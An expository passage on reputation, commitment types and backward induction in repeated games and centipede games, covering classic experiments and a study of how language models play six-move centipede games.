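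Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, show that a more complicated kind of doubt about round payoffs can replace any commitment type. They replace the tit-for-tat player with a "twin", who can make any move and wants only to maximize the sum of its round payoffs, but does not know what those payoffs are. The twin thinks it may have met an unusual opponent who will reward it for following tit-for-tat, and whose moves will show it which action is best in the last round, when no later reward is possible. It considers such opponents unlikely, but against an ordinary opponent it expects the same payoff whatever it does. Only the unlikely case therefore affects its choice, and tit-for-tat is its only reasonable plan.

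The ordinary players face the same problem as before, so they cooperate in the same way. An observer who saw only the moves could hardly tell which of the two models was right.

The twin's beliefs are intricate, and the construction needs players who don't know their own payoffs and who consider very different payoffs possible. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if everyone knows that all stage payoffs are close to those of a prisoner's dilemma, players defect throughout, however long the game is. In their example, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so their argument applies if it is common knowledge that every payoff is less than half a point from the number in the table.

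### Describing an opponent by its moves

These results give a practical reason to describe artificial opponents by what they do. A script that plays tit-for-tat has no payoffs. Assigning it a payoff of 1 for following tit-for-tat through the whole game and 0 otherwise only restates the rule, and no set of stage payoffs would add up to that payoff. An analyst who considered only uncertainty about the script's stage payoffs could wrongly conclude that cooperation was hopeless.

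It may be impossible to recover the payoffs of trained programs and language models from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) divides an agent's full rule of behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into moves. Many combinations of the two produce the same behavior. Tit-for-tat, for example, could come from a perfect planner that is rewarded for copying its opponent, or from a planner that ignores its reward and copies anyway. Even an observer who can predict every move can't learn which combination is correct by watching for longer. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), an observer who also knew how the agent's planning departs from perfect rationality could work out its preferences, but people who face an anonymous account rarely know this.

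To use the result of Kreps and colleagues, players need only the probability that the opponent's next move depends on their own last move. An opponent that cooperates in 90 percent of rounds whatever the player does gives a payoff-maximizing player no reason to cooperate, but one that cooperates in 60 percent of rounds because it copies the player's last move does. An average cooperation rate hides this difference, so it is better to count separately how often the opponent cooperates after the player cooperates and after the player defects.

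Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, describes language models by their moves and compares some models' habit of cooperating until the last round with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described.

Following a fixed rule of behavior can be rational. A bot's owner may accept a loss in the last round of each game so that the bot becomes known as reliable across thousands of games. An opponent in a single game can treat the bot as a commitment type without knowing why it follows the rule. As Wolitzky stresses, however, the prediction depends on which commitment type the model includes, and similar results exist for other rules, including some with short memories.

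### Cooperation from beliefs alone

The reputation model also assumes equilibrium, meaning that each player correctly anticipates how every type of opponent will play. Two strangers who meet once on a server may have no way to form such expectations. Epistemic game theory drops this assumption and studies what players could do given only some conditions on their beliefs. Under these conditions, rational players can cooperate even if nobody thinks that a tit-for-tat player might exist.

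The main condition is strong belief in rationality. A player with this belief keeps thinking that the opponent is rational as long as some rational strategy could explain the opponent's moves so far. A rational player always defects in the last round. If it also strongly believes that its opponent is rational, it expects defection in the last round whatever happens earlier, so it defects in the last two. Each further layer, such as strongly believing that the opponent has this belief too, adds one more round of defection. In a ten-round game, a player with three layers defects in the last four rounds, and two players who each have nine layers defect in every round.

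Before those final rounds, almost any pattern of play is possible if players can hold a wide enough range of beliefs. A player has reason to cooperate if they expect the opponent to punish a defection, and to defect if they expect forgiveness. Forgiving can also be rational if a player thinks that it will restore cooperation and that retaliating will lead to defection for the rest of the game.

In a five-round game between players with one layer each, for example, the first player may defect in round 1 because it expects forgiveness. This plan succeeds only if the second player cooperates in round 2, which it does only if it is forgiving. Suppose the second player instead defects in round 2 because it too expects forgiveness. The first player, which cooperated in that round, forgives the defection, so both cooperate in round 3. Both then defect in rounds 4 and 5. Each player acted rationally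 on its beliefs, although some of those beliefs were wrong.

In the reputation model, the length of the final run of defections therefore depends on how likely tit-for-tat is, while in the epistemic account it depends on how many layers of belief the players have. The epistemic account also makes much weaker predictions about earlier rounds, because it allows defection, retaliation and forgiveness in almost any order. Under this account, a player who is sure that its opponent will defect in the last three rounds, whatever happens, should start defecting in the fourth from last. Whether it should cooperate before then depends on how it expects the opponent to respond to a defection.

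## Centipede game: when passing pays

In the centipede game, a selfish player can often decide whether to pass just from the probability that the opponent will pass at the next move, whereas in a long prisoner's dilemma a player has to guess how an opponent will react to cooperation and defection over many rounds. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested how people play a version of the game in which the money doubles with every pass.

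### The one-in-seven rule

Two players, Red and Blue, start with one pile of 40 cents and one of 10 cents. Red moves first and can take or pass. A player who takes gets the larger pile, the other player gets the smaller one, and the game ends. Passing doubles both piles and gives the other player the same choice. The amounts below come from *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an account of the experiment in the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science*.

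| How the game ends | Red gets | Blue gets |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Blue takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Red takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Blue takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

A selfish Blue takes at move 4, because taking pays $3.20 and passing pays $1.60. By backward induction, Red would also take at move 3, Blue at move 2 and Red at move 1.

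Suppose Red thinks that Blue will pass at move 2 with probability q. Taking at move 1 gives Red 40 cents. If Red passes, it gets 20 cents if Blue takes and can get $1.60 at move 3 if Blue passes. Red therefore risks 20 cents for the chance to gain $1.20. Passing is better if 0.20(1 − q) + 1.60q > 0.40, which means q > 1/7, or about 14 percent.

The threshold is also 1/7 at moves 2 and 3, because all the amounts double with each move. Move 4 is the last, so a selfish Blue takes there regardless of its beliefs. A player might pass at an earlier move with q slightly below 1/7, but only if it also expects to gain by passing again at its next turn.

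For other payoffs, the threshold is what the player loses if it passes and the opponent takes, divided by the difference between what the player gets by taking at its next turn and what it gets if the opponent takes first. As Rosenthal advised, the player needs only a probability for the opponent's next move, whatever the reason for that move.

### Selfish players among a few altruists

McKelvey and Palfrey explained passing by suggesting that some players might be altruists. At move 4, passing costs Blue $1.60 and gives Red an extra $5.60, so Blue prefers to pass if it values a dollar for Red at more than 2/7 of a dollar (about 29 cents) for itself. The ratio is the same at every earlier move, so such a player always passes, even if the other player is certain to take next. Like the strong store in the chain-store game, an altruist has unusual preferences that lead to the same action every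 time.

If more than one player in seven is an altruist, selfish players pass until move 4. If altruists are rarer, for example if everyone knows that 5 percent of players are altruists, selfish players have to randomize.

A selfish Blue takes at move 4, so Red gains by passing at move 3 only if at least one in seven of the remaining Blues is an altruist. This is why selfish Blues randomize between taking and passing at move 2, and a weak chain store randomizes between fighting and acquiescing for the same reason.

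In equilibrium, altruists make up one in seven of the Blues who pass at move 2. Out of 100 Blues, all 5 altruists and 30 of the 95 selfish players pass, while the other 65 take. One in seven Reds passes at move 3, counting all the altruists and about 10 percent of the selfish Reds, which leaves selfish Blues indifferent between taking and passing at move 2. Every Red passes at move 1, because the chance that Blue will then pass is 35 percent, well above the 1/7 needed to make passing worthwhile.

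The probability of taking is therefore zero at move 1, 65 percent at move 2 and 86 percent at moves 3 and 4. It rises because the end gets closer. The growing pot has no effect, since the amounts at risk and to gain double together. Making the game two moves longer adds two moves at which everyone passes. Red would take at move 3 with probability 86 percent in the four-move game but never in the six-move game, although the piles at that move are the same size.

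Small changes in the share of altruists can have large effects. If altruists make up less than 1/49 of players, selfish Reds start to take at move 1. With 1 percent altruists, 93 percent of Reds take at move 1.

### What the students did

McKelvey and Palfrey recruited 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played over a computer network in seven sessions of 18 or 20 people. Each student took part in only one session, kept the same role (Red or Blue) throughout, and met each opponent only once, so nobody could build a reputation with an opponent from one game to the next. Some sessions used a six-move game, and others multiplied the payoffs of the four-move game by four. According to Engineering & Science, one player earned $75 in less than an hour. Taking at once in every ordinary game would have earned $7, including a $3 fee for showing up.

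*Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of 662 games across all versions ended at the first move. EconPort, a website on experimental economics, puts the share at 7 percent for the four-move game, 1 percent for the six-move game and 15 percent for the high-payoff version. Higher stakes made early taking more common, but most players still passed at the first move.

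*Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) lists how many games reached each move. The last column below shows what the altruist model predicts if 5 percent of players are altruists and no one makes mistakes.

| Game and move | Games that reached it | Share of these in which the player took | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move, 1 | 281 | 7% | 0% |
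| Four-move, 2 | 261 | 38% | 65% |
| Four-move, 3 | 161 | 64% | 86% |
| Four-move, 4 | 57 | 75% | 86% |
| Six-move, 1 | 281 | 1% | 0% |
| Six-move, 2 | 279 | 6% | 0% |
| Six-move, 3 | 261 | 21% | 0% |
| Six-move, 4 | 205 | 53% | 65% |
| Six-move, 5 | 97 | 73% | 86% |
| Six-move, 6 | 26 | 85% | 86% |

Of the four-move games, 7 percent ended at move 1, 36 percent at move 2, 37 percent at move 3 and 15 percent at move 4. In the other 5 percent, nobody took. The six-move games ended most often at move 4 (38 percent), followed by move 5 (25 percent) and move 3 (20 percent).

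Against these students, passing paid at every move of the four-move game except the last. Blue passed at move 2 in 62 percent of the games that got that far, Red passed at move 3 in 36 percent, and Blue passed at move 4 in 25 percent, all above the one in seven needed to make passing on the previous move pay. A Red who always passed would have averaged about $1.42 a game, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. That estimate depends heavily on only 14 passes at move 4, but even a Red who took at move 3 would have averaged $1.06.

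The altruist model correctly predicts that taking becomes more common towards the end, and that it starts later in the longer game. But with 5 percent altruists, the model predicts zero probability of taking at move 1, and 20 Reds in the four-move games took there. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added random errors, such as pressing the wrong key, and let players differ in how many altruists they expected to meet. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, report that the estimated share of altruists was then about 5 percent and that both additions were statistically significant.

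That estimate depends on how the model accounts for passing at the last move. In the four-move game, a quarter of the Blues who reached move 4 passed, while the model without errors predicts only one in seven. Nagel and Tang (1998) point out in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form* that the estimate is low because the model treats some of these passes as errors. Nine of the 138 students passed at every opportunity, and only one took at every opportunity.

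### Passing when the pot doesn't grow

*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) tested whether altruism explained passing by using a pot that always held $3.20. Red moved first and could end the game at once with $1.60 each. Each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger one, so a Blue who took at move 2 got $2.00 and left Red with $1.20. An altruist has little reason to pass in this game, since passing makes the split less equal and adds nothing to the total.

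Passing is also a worse bet for a selfish player. At move 1, Red risks 40 cents for the chance to gain 70 cents, so passing pays on average only if the chance of that gain is above 36 percent. This threshold rises to 68 percent at move 2 and 80 percent at move 3.

Most Reds still passed at first. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that in the first round, 28 percent of six-move games ended at move 1 and 55 percent at move 2, compared with 37 and 17 percent of ten-move games. In the six-move games, Blue passed only 24 percent of the time when it got the chance, so passing at move 1 lowered Red's average payoff. Blue passed 73 percent of the time in the ten-move games, where passing at move 1 raised Red's average payoff. Players in both games took earlier as they gained experience.

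Fey and colleagues explained these results with a quantal response equilibrium. In this model, players make mistakes, but the more money a mistake loses, the less often they make it. They also take each other's mistakes into account. If taking earns d dollars more on average than passing, the odds of taking are e^(λd) to 1. When λ is zero, players choose at random, and as λ grows, their play approaches best responses.

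In the same model of the doubling game, a small chance of a mistake at the end produces a good deal of passing earlier. The estimate of λ for the four-move version is 1.7. At move 4, taking is worth $1.60 more than passing, so Blue takes 94 percent of the time. The 6 percent chance of a mistake makes passing at move 3 worth about $1.15. Taking is worth $1.60, but the gap is small enough that Red takes only 68 percent of the time. Blue therefore has a 32 percent chance of profiting from a pass at move 2, well above the one in seven needed to break even, and takes only 32 percent of the time at that move. Red takes 25 percent of the time at move 1.

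However, this model predicts too much taking at the first move, where only 7 percent of students took, and at the last move. Adding 4 percent altruists improves the overall fit and lowers the first-move prediction to 9 percent, but the last-move prediction stays at 94 percent, compared with 75 percent in the experiment. For the six-move game, the best estimate is 3 percent altruists. So errors alone can explain passing in the constant-sum game, but a few altruists help explain play when the pot grows.

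### Limited reasoning and learning

Another explanation is that players reason only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, a level-0 player might choose at random, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level below. In the four-move game, a level-1 Red always passes, because a random Blue passes half the time. A level-2 Red expects Blue to take at move 4, so it takes at move 3. A level-3 Blue expects that and takes at move 2, and only a level-4 Red takes at move 1. These players are all selfish, and none expects to meet an altruist.

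Kawagoe and Takizawa compared the level-k model with the quantal response model on players' first games. The level-k model consistently predicted play better, even when the quantal response model included altruists.

Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games in which the explanations predict different behavior. The pot grew in some games, and stayed constant, shrank or varied in others. Participants planned their moves in every game without learning what anyone else did. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many people each explanation fitted. Only about 10 percent of participants took at the first move in most of the games. Level-k reasoning and quantal response each explained a large group of players, while altruism and other social preferences explained very few. The model of selfish players who expect some opponents always to pass also added little explanatory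 power.

This is good evidence against altruism as the main reason for passing in a first game. It is weaker evidence about repeated play, because the experiment was designed to give participants nothing to learn from.

To study learning, Nagel and Tang had students at the University of Bonn play a 12-move game 100 times against randomly chosen opponents. The pot grew by about 40 percent at each pass, and players chose in advance when to take. Players in the first role planned to take at the first move only 0.5 percent of the time, and none of the five sessions moved clearly towards immediate taking. Most plans were to take between moves 7 and 10.

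The payoffs help explain why players didn't shift towards taking on the first move as they gained experience. When the pot grows more slowly, passing is worthwhile if the opponent has at least about a 40 percent chance of passing in turn. Across the whole experiment, the students passed often enough to make passing profitable up to move 8 and roughly break even at move 9. A player who learned only from their own earnings would therefore have had no reason to start taking on the first move.

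Kawagoe and Takizawa describe an experiment by Rapoport and colleagues (2003) in which, by contrast, players rarely passed. Three players took turns, they could earn thousands of dollars, and everyone got nothing if nobody took. Too many things changed at once to show that the stakes were the cause.

### Chess players

Chess players are used to reasoning backwards from a later position, so they seem like good subjects for testing whether people pass because they can't do backward induction. Two studies of chess players got opposite results.

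In 2009, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that chess players facing other chess players ended the game at the first move 69 percent of the time. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first did so. Chess players ended the game immediately less often against students, which suggests they were responding to what they expected of their opponents.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 chess players at two US tournaments. Only 3.9 percent of games ended at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first ended the game there. The piles started at $4 and $1 and doubled with each pass, so the threshold was again one in seven.

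Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play the game race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Since one player wins everything, kindness and hopes of cooperation play no part. Nearly 60 percent of the chess players found the solution, but none of those who played it perfectly ended the centipede game at the first move. They passed about 84 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as players who showed no skill at the race.

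These results make it unlikely that passing comes mainly from an inability to reason backwards, but they don't explain why the two studies disagree. Players in the earlier study knew that they were facing another chess player. Levitt and colleagues kept opponents anonymous, though players at a chess tournament could probably guess. Different expectations could account for both results, because a Grandmaster who is sure that the next player will take should take first, but should pass if there seems to be even a 20 percent chance that the next player will pass.

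Skill at backward induction is therefore a poor predictor of how a player will act in the centipede game. Passing would earn more on average than taking even against a population in which 69 percent took at every move, because the remaining 31 percent is more than twice the threshold.

### Language models in the centipede game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models with people in two six-move games. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever takes gets three quarters of it. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" game and half the pot each in the "fair-end" game. The zero-end game had 164 human participants and the fair-end game had 162.

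Passing becomes harder to justify as the game goes on because the pot grows by a fixed amount rather than doubling. The threshold for passing is about 14 percent at move 1, 33 percent at move 2, 45 percent at move 3 and 54 percent at move 4. At move 5, taking earns 150 points, more than passing could earn in either game.

Saponara and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, two of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B. They described the game and the moves so far to each model, asked it to take or pass, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. In one set of prompts the model was a participant, and in another it was an expert predicting what a participant would do. The models did not reason before answering or play against a live opponent.

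Their default play varied widely:

- GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took with near certainty at most moves.
- GPT-5.4 took with near certainty from move 3 onwards.
- GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B took less often at move 4 of both games and at move 6 of the fair-end game.
- GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game. In the zero-end game, it became likely to take only in the second half.

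Most of the models played similarly in both games, but people passed more when the game could end in an even split. The models' choices were far more predictable than people's. Three of the models (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B) passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 percent of the time, so their moves may not reflect the payoffs at all.

Saponara and colleagues then tried to make the models play more like people by giving them social preferences. They used social value orientation, which measures how much weight someone gives to another person's earnings, based on six choices about how to divide points. The human participants gave 56 different patterns of answers. Each model played the game once for every pattern, instructed to act on the preferences in that pattern, and the researchers weighted the results by how common each pattern was.

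Telling the models to be more generous made them take less often at every move except the last one of the zero-end game, where passing would leave both players with nothing. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of taking fell from 32 to 24 percentage points in the zero-end game and from 46 to 28 in the fair-end game. The best model in each game came within about 10 points of people's probabilities.

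In the zero-end game, a program that chose at random, taking with probability one half at every move, was closer to human play than six of the eight models, even after the models received the human preferences. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models were closer to human play than this program.

The models' answers to the questionnaire did not predict how they played. The answers also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for a prediction instead of a choice. Asking a model how generous it is therefore seems a poor way to estimate how likely it is to pass.

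It is better to measure that chance directly, using the exact game and prompt. In the fair-end game, a player who moves first against GPT-5.1 could pass twice and then take 150 points at move 5, if GPT-5.1 kept to its default play. Against a model that takes at move 2, the first pass would lower the player's payoff from 30 points to 20. These models answered without reasoning, so a newer model, or the same one with reasoning switched on, would need a new measurement.

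## Choosing which opponent types to allow for

In the centipede game, a player can often decide what to do using only the chance that the opponent will pass next. When reputation matters, predicting play also depends on which opponent types the players consider possible. A 10 percent chance that a chain store always fights keeps most entrants out of a long game, but a small chance that it always acquiesces has no effect, as Wolitzky notes. An entrant therefore learns very little from knowing only that the store might be irrational.

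### Many short-term opponents

The list of types matters least when one patient player meets a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that such a player earns at least about as much as it would by publicly committing to its best single action, provided opponents give some positive probability to a type that always takes that action. The result holds in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the opponents consider possible.

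Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that chooses between high and low effort and a customer who chooses between a custom and a standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer buys custom | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single round the customer buys the standard product and both get 1. If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, customers would buy the custom product and the firm would get 2. A customer prefers the custom product only if the probability of high effort is above one half.

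Suppose customers think there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is committed to high effort. A strategic firm can imitate that type by choosing high effort in every round. After each round, customers use Bayes' rule to update the probability of the committed type, dividing it by the probability they had given to high effort from any type. A customer who bought the standard product had given high effort a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the committed type at least doubles. Six doublings would take it from 1 percent to 64 percent, and a seventh would take it past 100, so at most six customers can buy the standard product, however long the game lasts. The general limit is ln(prior)/ln(threshold), rounded down. Here the prior is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, which gives 6.6, or six customers after rounding.

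In the worst case, these six rounds come first and the firm earns nothing in them. How much this lowers its average payoff depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value now of one point in the next round. A discount factor of 0.95 can also represent a 5 percent chance that the match ends after each round. The rounds after the first six carry a share δ⁶ of the total weight, so the firm's average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.47 for δ = 0.95 and 1.88 for δ = 0.99.

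| Prior that the firm is committed | Most rounds of doubt | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.95 | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| 1 percent | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 percent | 9 | 1.26 | 1.83 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.75 | 1.65 |

The firm can get 1 per round by always choosing low effort, so a guarantee of 0.75 adds nothing. With the same 1 percent prior, a firm that plays 100 rounds and doesn't discount also averages at least 1.88 per round, because it loses at most six rounds.

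The argument holds even if other types are possible. Suppose 30 percent of firms run a script that exerts high effort ten times and low effort from then on. The eleventh customer may well buy the standard product, but one more round of high effort rules the script out. The players also don't have to be in equilibrium. According to Wolitzky, it is enough that opponents best respond to some strategy the strategic player might use, and that the strategic player best responds to the opponents' play.

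The guarantee covers the firm's payoff but restricts its behavior much less. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) calculate the lowest frequency with which a patient player can take the action it wants to be known for. By their formula, a firm with these payoffs makes high effort in every round in some equilibria but in only about a third of rounds in others, when later rounds are given less weight.

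Opponents must also be able to see what the player does. If customers can refuse to buy, they may never find out whether the firm would have chosen high effort. Mailath and Samuelson describe such a game with an equilibrium in which nobody buys and the firm earns nothing, even though it might be committed to high effort. A chain store doesn't have this problem, because it gains when entrants stay away.

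*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) extends the reputation guarantee, for one class of games, to opponents who remember only the last few rounds. But *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) shows that opponents can learn so slowly that reputation fails, even though each of them plays only once.

A player can be worse off when the only irrational type opponents allow for is a bad one than when opponents have no doubts about the player. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Ely and Välimäki in which a doctor sees whether each patient needs a major or a minor treatment. An honest doctor and the patients both want the right one. Patients see which treatments the doctor gave in the past, but not whether they were right, and suspect that the doctor may be a type that always gives the major treatment. An honest doctor close to losing all patients would avoid the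 major treatment even when a patient needs it. Patients foresee this and stay away, so the doctor has a reason to start avoiding the major treatment sooner, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier stage. If the doctor cares enough about the future and patients would always hire a doctor they knew to be honest, the only equilibrium outcome is that nobody ever hires the doctor.

### Long-term opponents

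A long-term opponent may be sure of the player's next move and still not play its best response, because it fears what would happen afterwards. Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Schmidt (1992), *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. The patient player chooses Top or Bottom, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
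| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The patient player would like to commit to Top, because the opponent would then choose Left and both would get 10. The opponent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the player always chooses Top, a 10 percent chance that the player is a punisher, and an 80 percent chance that the player is strategic. A punisher chooses Top until play departs from the expected pattern, then chooses Bottom from then on.

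In one equilibrium, the player always chooses Top and the opponent alternates between Left and Right. The opponent averages 9.5. If it chose Left when it was supposed to choose Right, it would get 10 a round from a player who wasn't a punisher and at most 1 from a punisher. That would average at most 9.1, so the opponent keeps to the pattern, and the patient player averages 1.5 instead of 10. Choosing Top for longer doesn't help, because a punisher would have chosen Top in all those rounds too.

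The harm depends on how common punishers are. If they made up 1 percent of players, a patient opponent would keep to a pattern of this kind only if it chose Right in less than 9 percent of rounds, which would leave the patient player with about 8.5. But the danger remains even if nobody believes in punishers. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which the strategic player does the punishing itself.

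Schmidt found that the guarantee still holds if the preferred action limits the opponent to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. The opponent then risks nothing by playing its best response. Fighting in the chain-store game meets this condition, since an entrant can always get zero by staying out. The player must also be much more patient than its opponent. For other games, *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a guarantee that is generally lower than Fudenberg and Levine's.

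Noise in what the patient player observes can restore a strong guarantee. Celentani and colleagues assume that this player sees only a noisy signal of each move its opponent makes. The noise occasionally triggers each reward and punishment in the player's strategy, so the opponent eventually learns the whole strategy, including how the player reacts to moves that would otherwise never happen. The prior must include every deterministic rule that depends on a limited number of past rounds.

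In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If moves go wrong 1 percent of the time and the opponent is patient, an even more patient player earns close to 1.48 in every equilibrium. It could get this by alternating between cooperation and defection while the opponent always cooperates and earns almost nothing. The player has to be more patient when moves go wrong less often.

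With two equally patient players, reputation can fail even if they want the same thing. Wolitzky gives an example in which both players get 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each thinks the other may be committed to B. If each gives this a small enough probability and both are patient enough, there are still equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. A player would keep choosing B through only so many failed rounds to convince the other that it is committed, and the other can demand more evidence than that.

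### Results that depend on the type

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a suitably chosen type can support almost any average payoffs in a long two-player game with a fixed end, as long as each player gets more than it could be forced to accept. This holds even if the type's probability is arbitrarily small.

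Their simpler construction works in the prisoner's dilemma that Kreps and colleagues used for tit-for-tat, where each player gets 1 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while a lone cooperator loses 1. In one lopsided pattern, Row and Column both cooperate in three of every five rounds, and Row defects while Column cooperates in the other two, so Row averages 1.2 and Column 0.2. Suppose each player has a 10 percent chance of being a type that follows this pattern until someone breaks it and then always defects.

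If Column breaks the pattern, it gets at most 1.5 and then nothing. If it follows the pattern, it has a 10 percent chance of getting 0.2 a round for the rest of the game, and it loses at most 1 if a strategic Row breaks the pattern first. Following is therefore better until roughly the last 130 rounds. A 1,000-round game has an equilibrium in which Row exploits Column in two of every five rounds for the first 870 or so. A 10 percent chance of tit-for-tat supported at least 927 rounds of mutual cooperation in the same game.

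Schmidt objects that Fudenberg and Maskin pick one particular kind of craziness for each result, while real uncertainty would cover many kinds. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by whether the irrationality behind it is plausible. Tit-for-tat seems much more likely than a program that cooperates in a five-round cycle, including rounds in which its opponent exploits it, and punishes any departure from the cycle forever.

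Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, similarly object that the tit-for-tat result gets cooperation by assuming a cooperative rule. They allow for a broader list of opponent types. Each player thinks the other may be an automaton whose moves depend only on a limited number of its opponent's latest moves, and the list must include every automaton that always repeats one action.

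Their result covers games with common interests, where one outcome is better for both players than any other. In their example, two players get 2 each if both choose the good option, 1 each if both choose the bad one, and nothing if they choose differently. If the game is long enough and automata are rare enough, every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes gives both players close to 2. A worse outcome can't be an equilibrium of this kind, because one player could do better by pretending to be an automaton that always chooses the good option. The other would try different moves to learn which automaton it faced, and would end up choosing the good option too.

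Trying out moves is safe because these automata respond only to recent moves. If some of them punished a single wrong move forever, the other player might not risk experimenting, and both could stay stuck with a payoff of 1. Cooperation is therefore harder to establish on a server where some bots keep permanent blacklists than on one where every bot looks back only ten moves. The result also fails if players may randomize, even when their payoffs are identical.

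### Shares as well as types

Even a correct list of types may not determine the outcome. *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) studies two equally patient players who can offer each other binding deals while they play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. If the only commitment type is a tough one that defects, demands 1 and never accepts less, two strategic players each get 1 in every equilibrium, however rare that type is.

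Wolitzky then adds a soft type, which also defects and demands 1 but may accept a lower offer at any moment. If nine in ten commitment types are soft, a strategic player's payoff can be anything between 0.1 and 1.9, even though commitment types are no more common overall. Imitating the tough type no longer works well, because the opponent thinks it is probably facing a soft type and waits for a concession. The result depends on how many other types look like the tough type for a long time, not just on whether the tough type is on the list.

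### Reputations that wear out and types that change

A reputation may also fail to last. Suppose a product turns out well two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort, and customers see only the result. They are 99 percent sure that the firm is committed to high effort, and expect low effort from a strategic firm. One bad result lowers their confidence only to 98 percent, so a strategic firm can save effort with almost no damage to its reputation. After about 20 rounds of low effort, though, customers would typically think the firm as likely to be strategic as committed.

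*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that opponents eventually become certain that a strategic player is strategic. This holds if any signal can follow any action, opponents can identify an action from enough signals, and the player would prefer to depart from the committed action in a single round. If opponents see every move exactly, a reputation for a fixed action can last, because a single departure would reveal that the player is strategic.

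Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee still holds, because it concerns the average payoff expected at the start. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient firm with such noisy results expects at least 1.75 a round, but almost certainly ends up choosing low effort forever. The loss comes so late that it hardly affects the average. Someone who joins a relationship that has already lasted thousands of rounds can't rely on the guarantee. Cripps and colleagues conclude that models of lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing the uncertainty about types.

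Unnoticed replacement, as in the model of Ekmekci and colleagues, can do this. Suppose that customers see the effort of the firm with a 1 percent prior and a discount factor of 0.99, and that any replacement comes from the original population. Mailath and Samuelson's formula for this model guarantees about 1.71 a round after any history if replacement happens once in 100 rounds on average. The guarantee drops to 1.47 if replacement happens once in a million rounds, because customers who have lost trust have little reason to think that anything has changed. It drops to 1.50 if replacement happens once in ten rounds, because the firm's record is then weak evidence of its current type.

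In a related equilibrium adapted from Phelan, a firm can rebuild its reputation after making low effort. If 1 percent of firms are replaced each round and 10 percent of replacements are committed to high effort, customers who have just seen low effort put the probability that the firm is now committed at 0.1 percent. The firm must then make high effort for nine rounds before this probability rises above one half and every customer is again certain to buy the custom product.

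An agent's type can change between matches when its underlying model is updated. Suppose an opponent's record makes it 95 percent likely to be playing tit-for-tat, but there is a 20 percent chance that its owner has switched models since the last match. If 10 percent of the models in use play tit-for-tat, the probability that the opponent plays it in the next match is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78 percent. The chance of a switch is an estimate, and how much play changes between versions needs to be measured.

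The same calculation applies to the player's own agent. After an announced update, others should give less weight to its record, whether good or bad.

### A working procedure

The list should start with types already seen in the population, such as scripts that run on the server, models that people connect to it, and habits that experiments have found in people. Each type gets a share, estimated from counts where possible, and some share is left for rules that nobody has thought of. Types that behave alike for most of the match need separate shares if they differ at the end or after a surprise.

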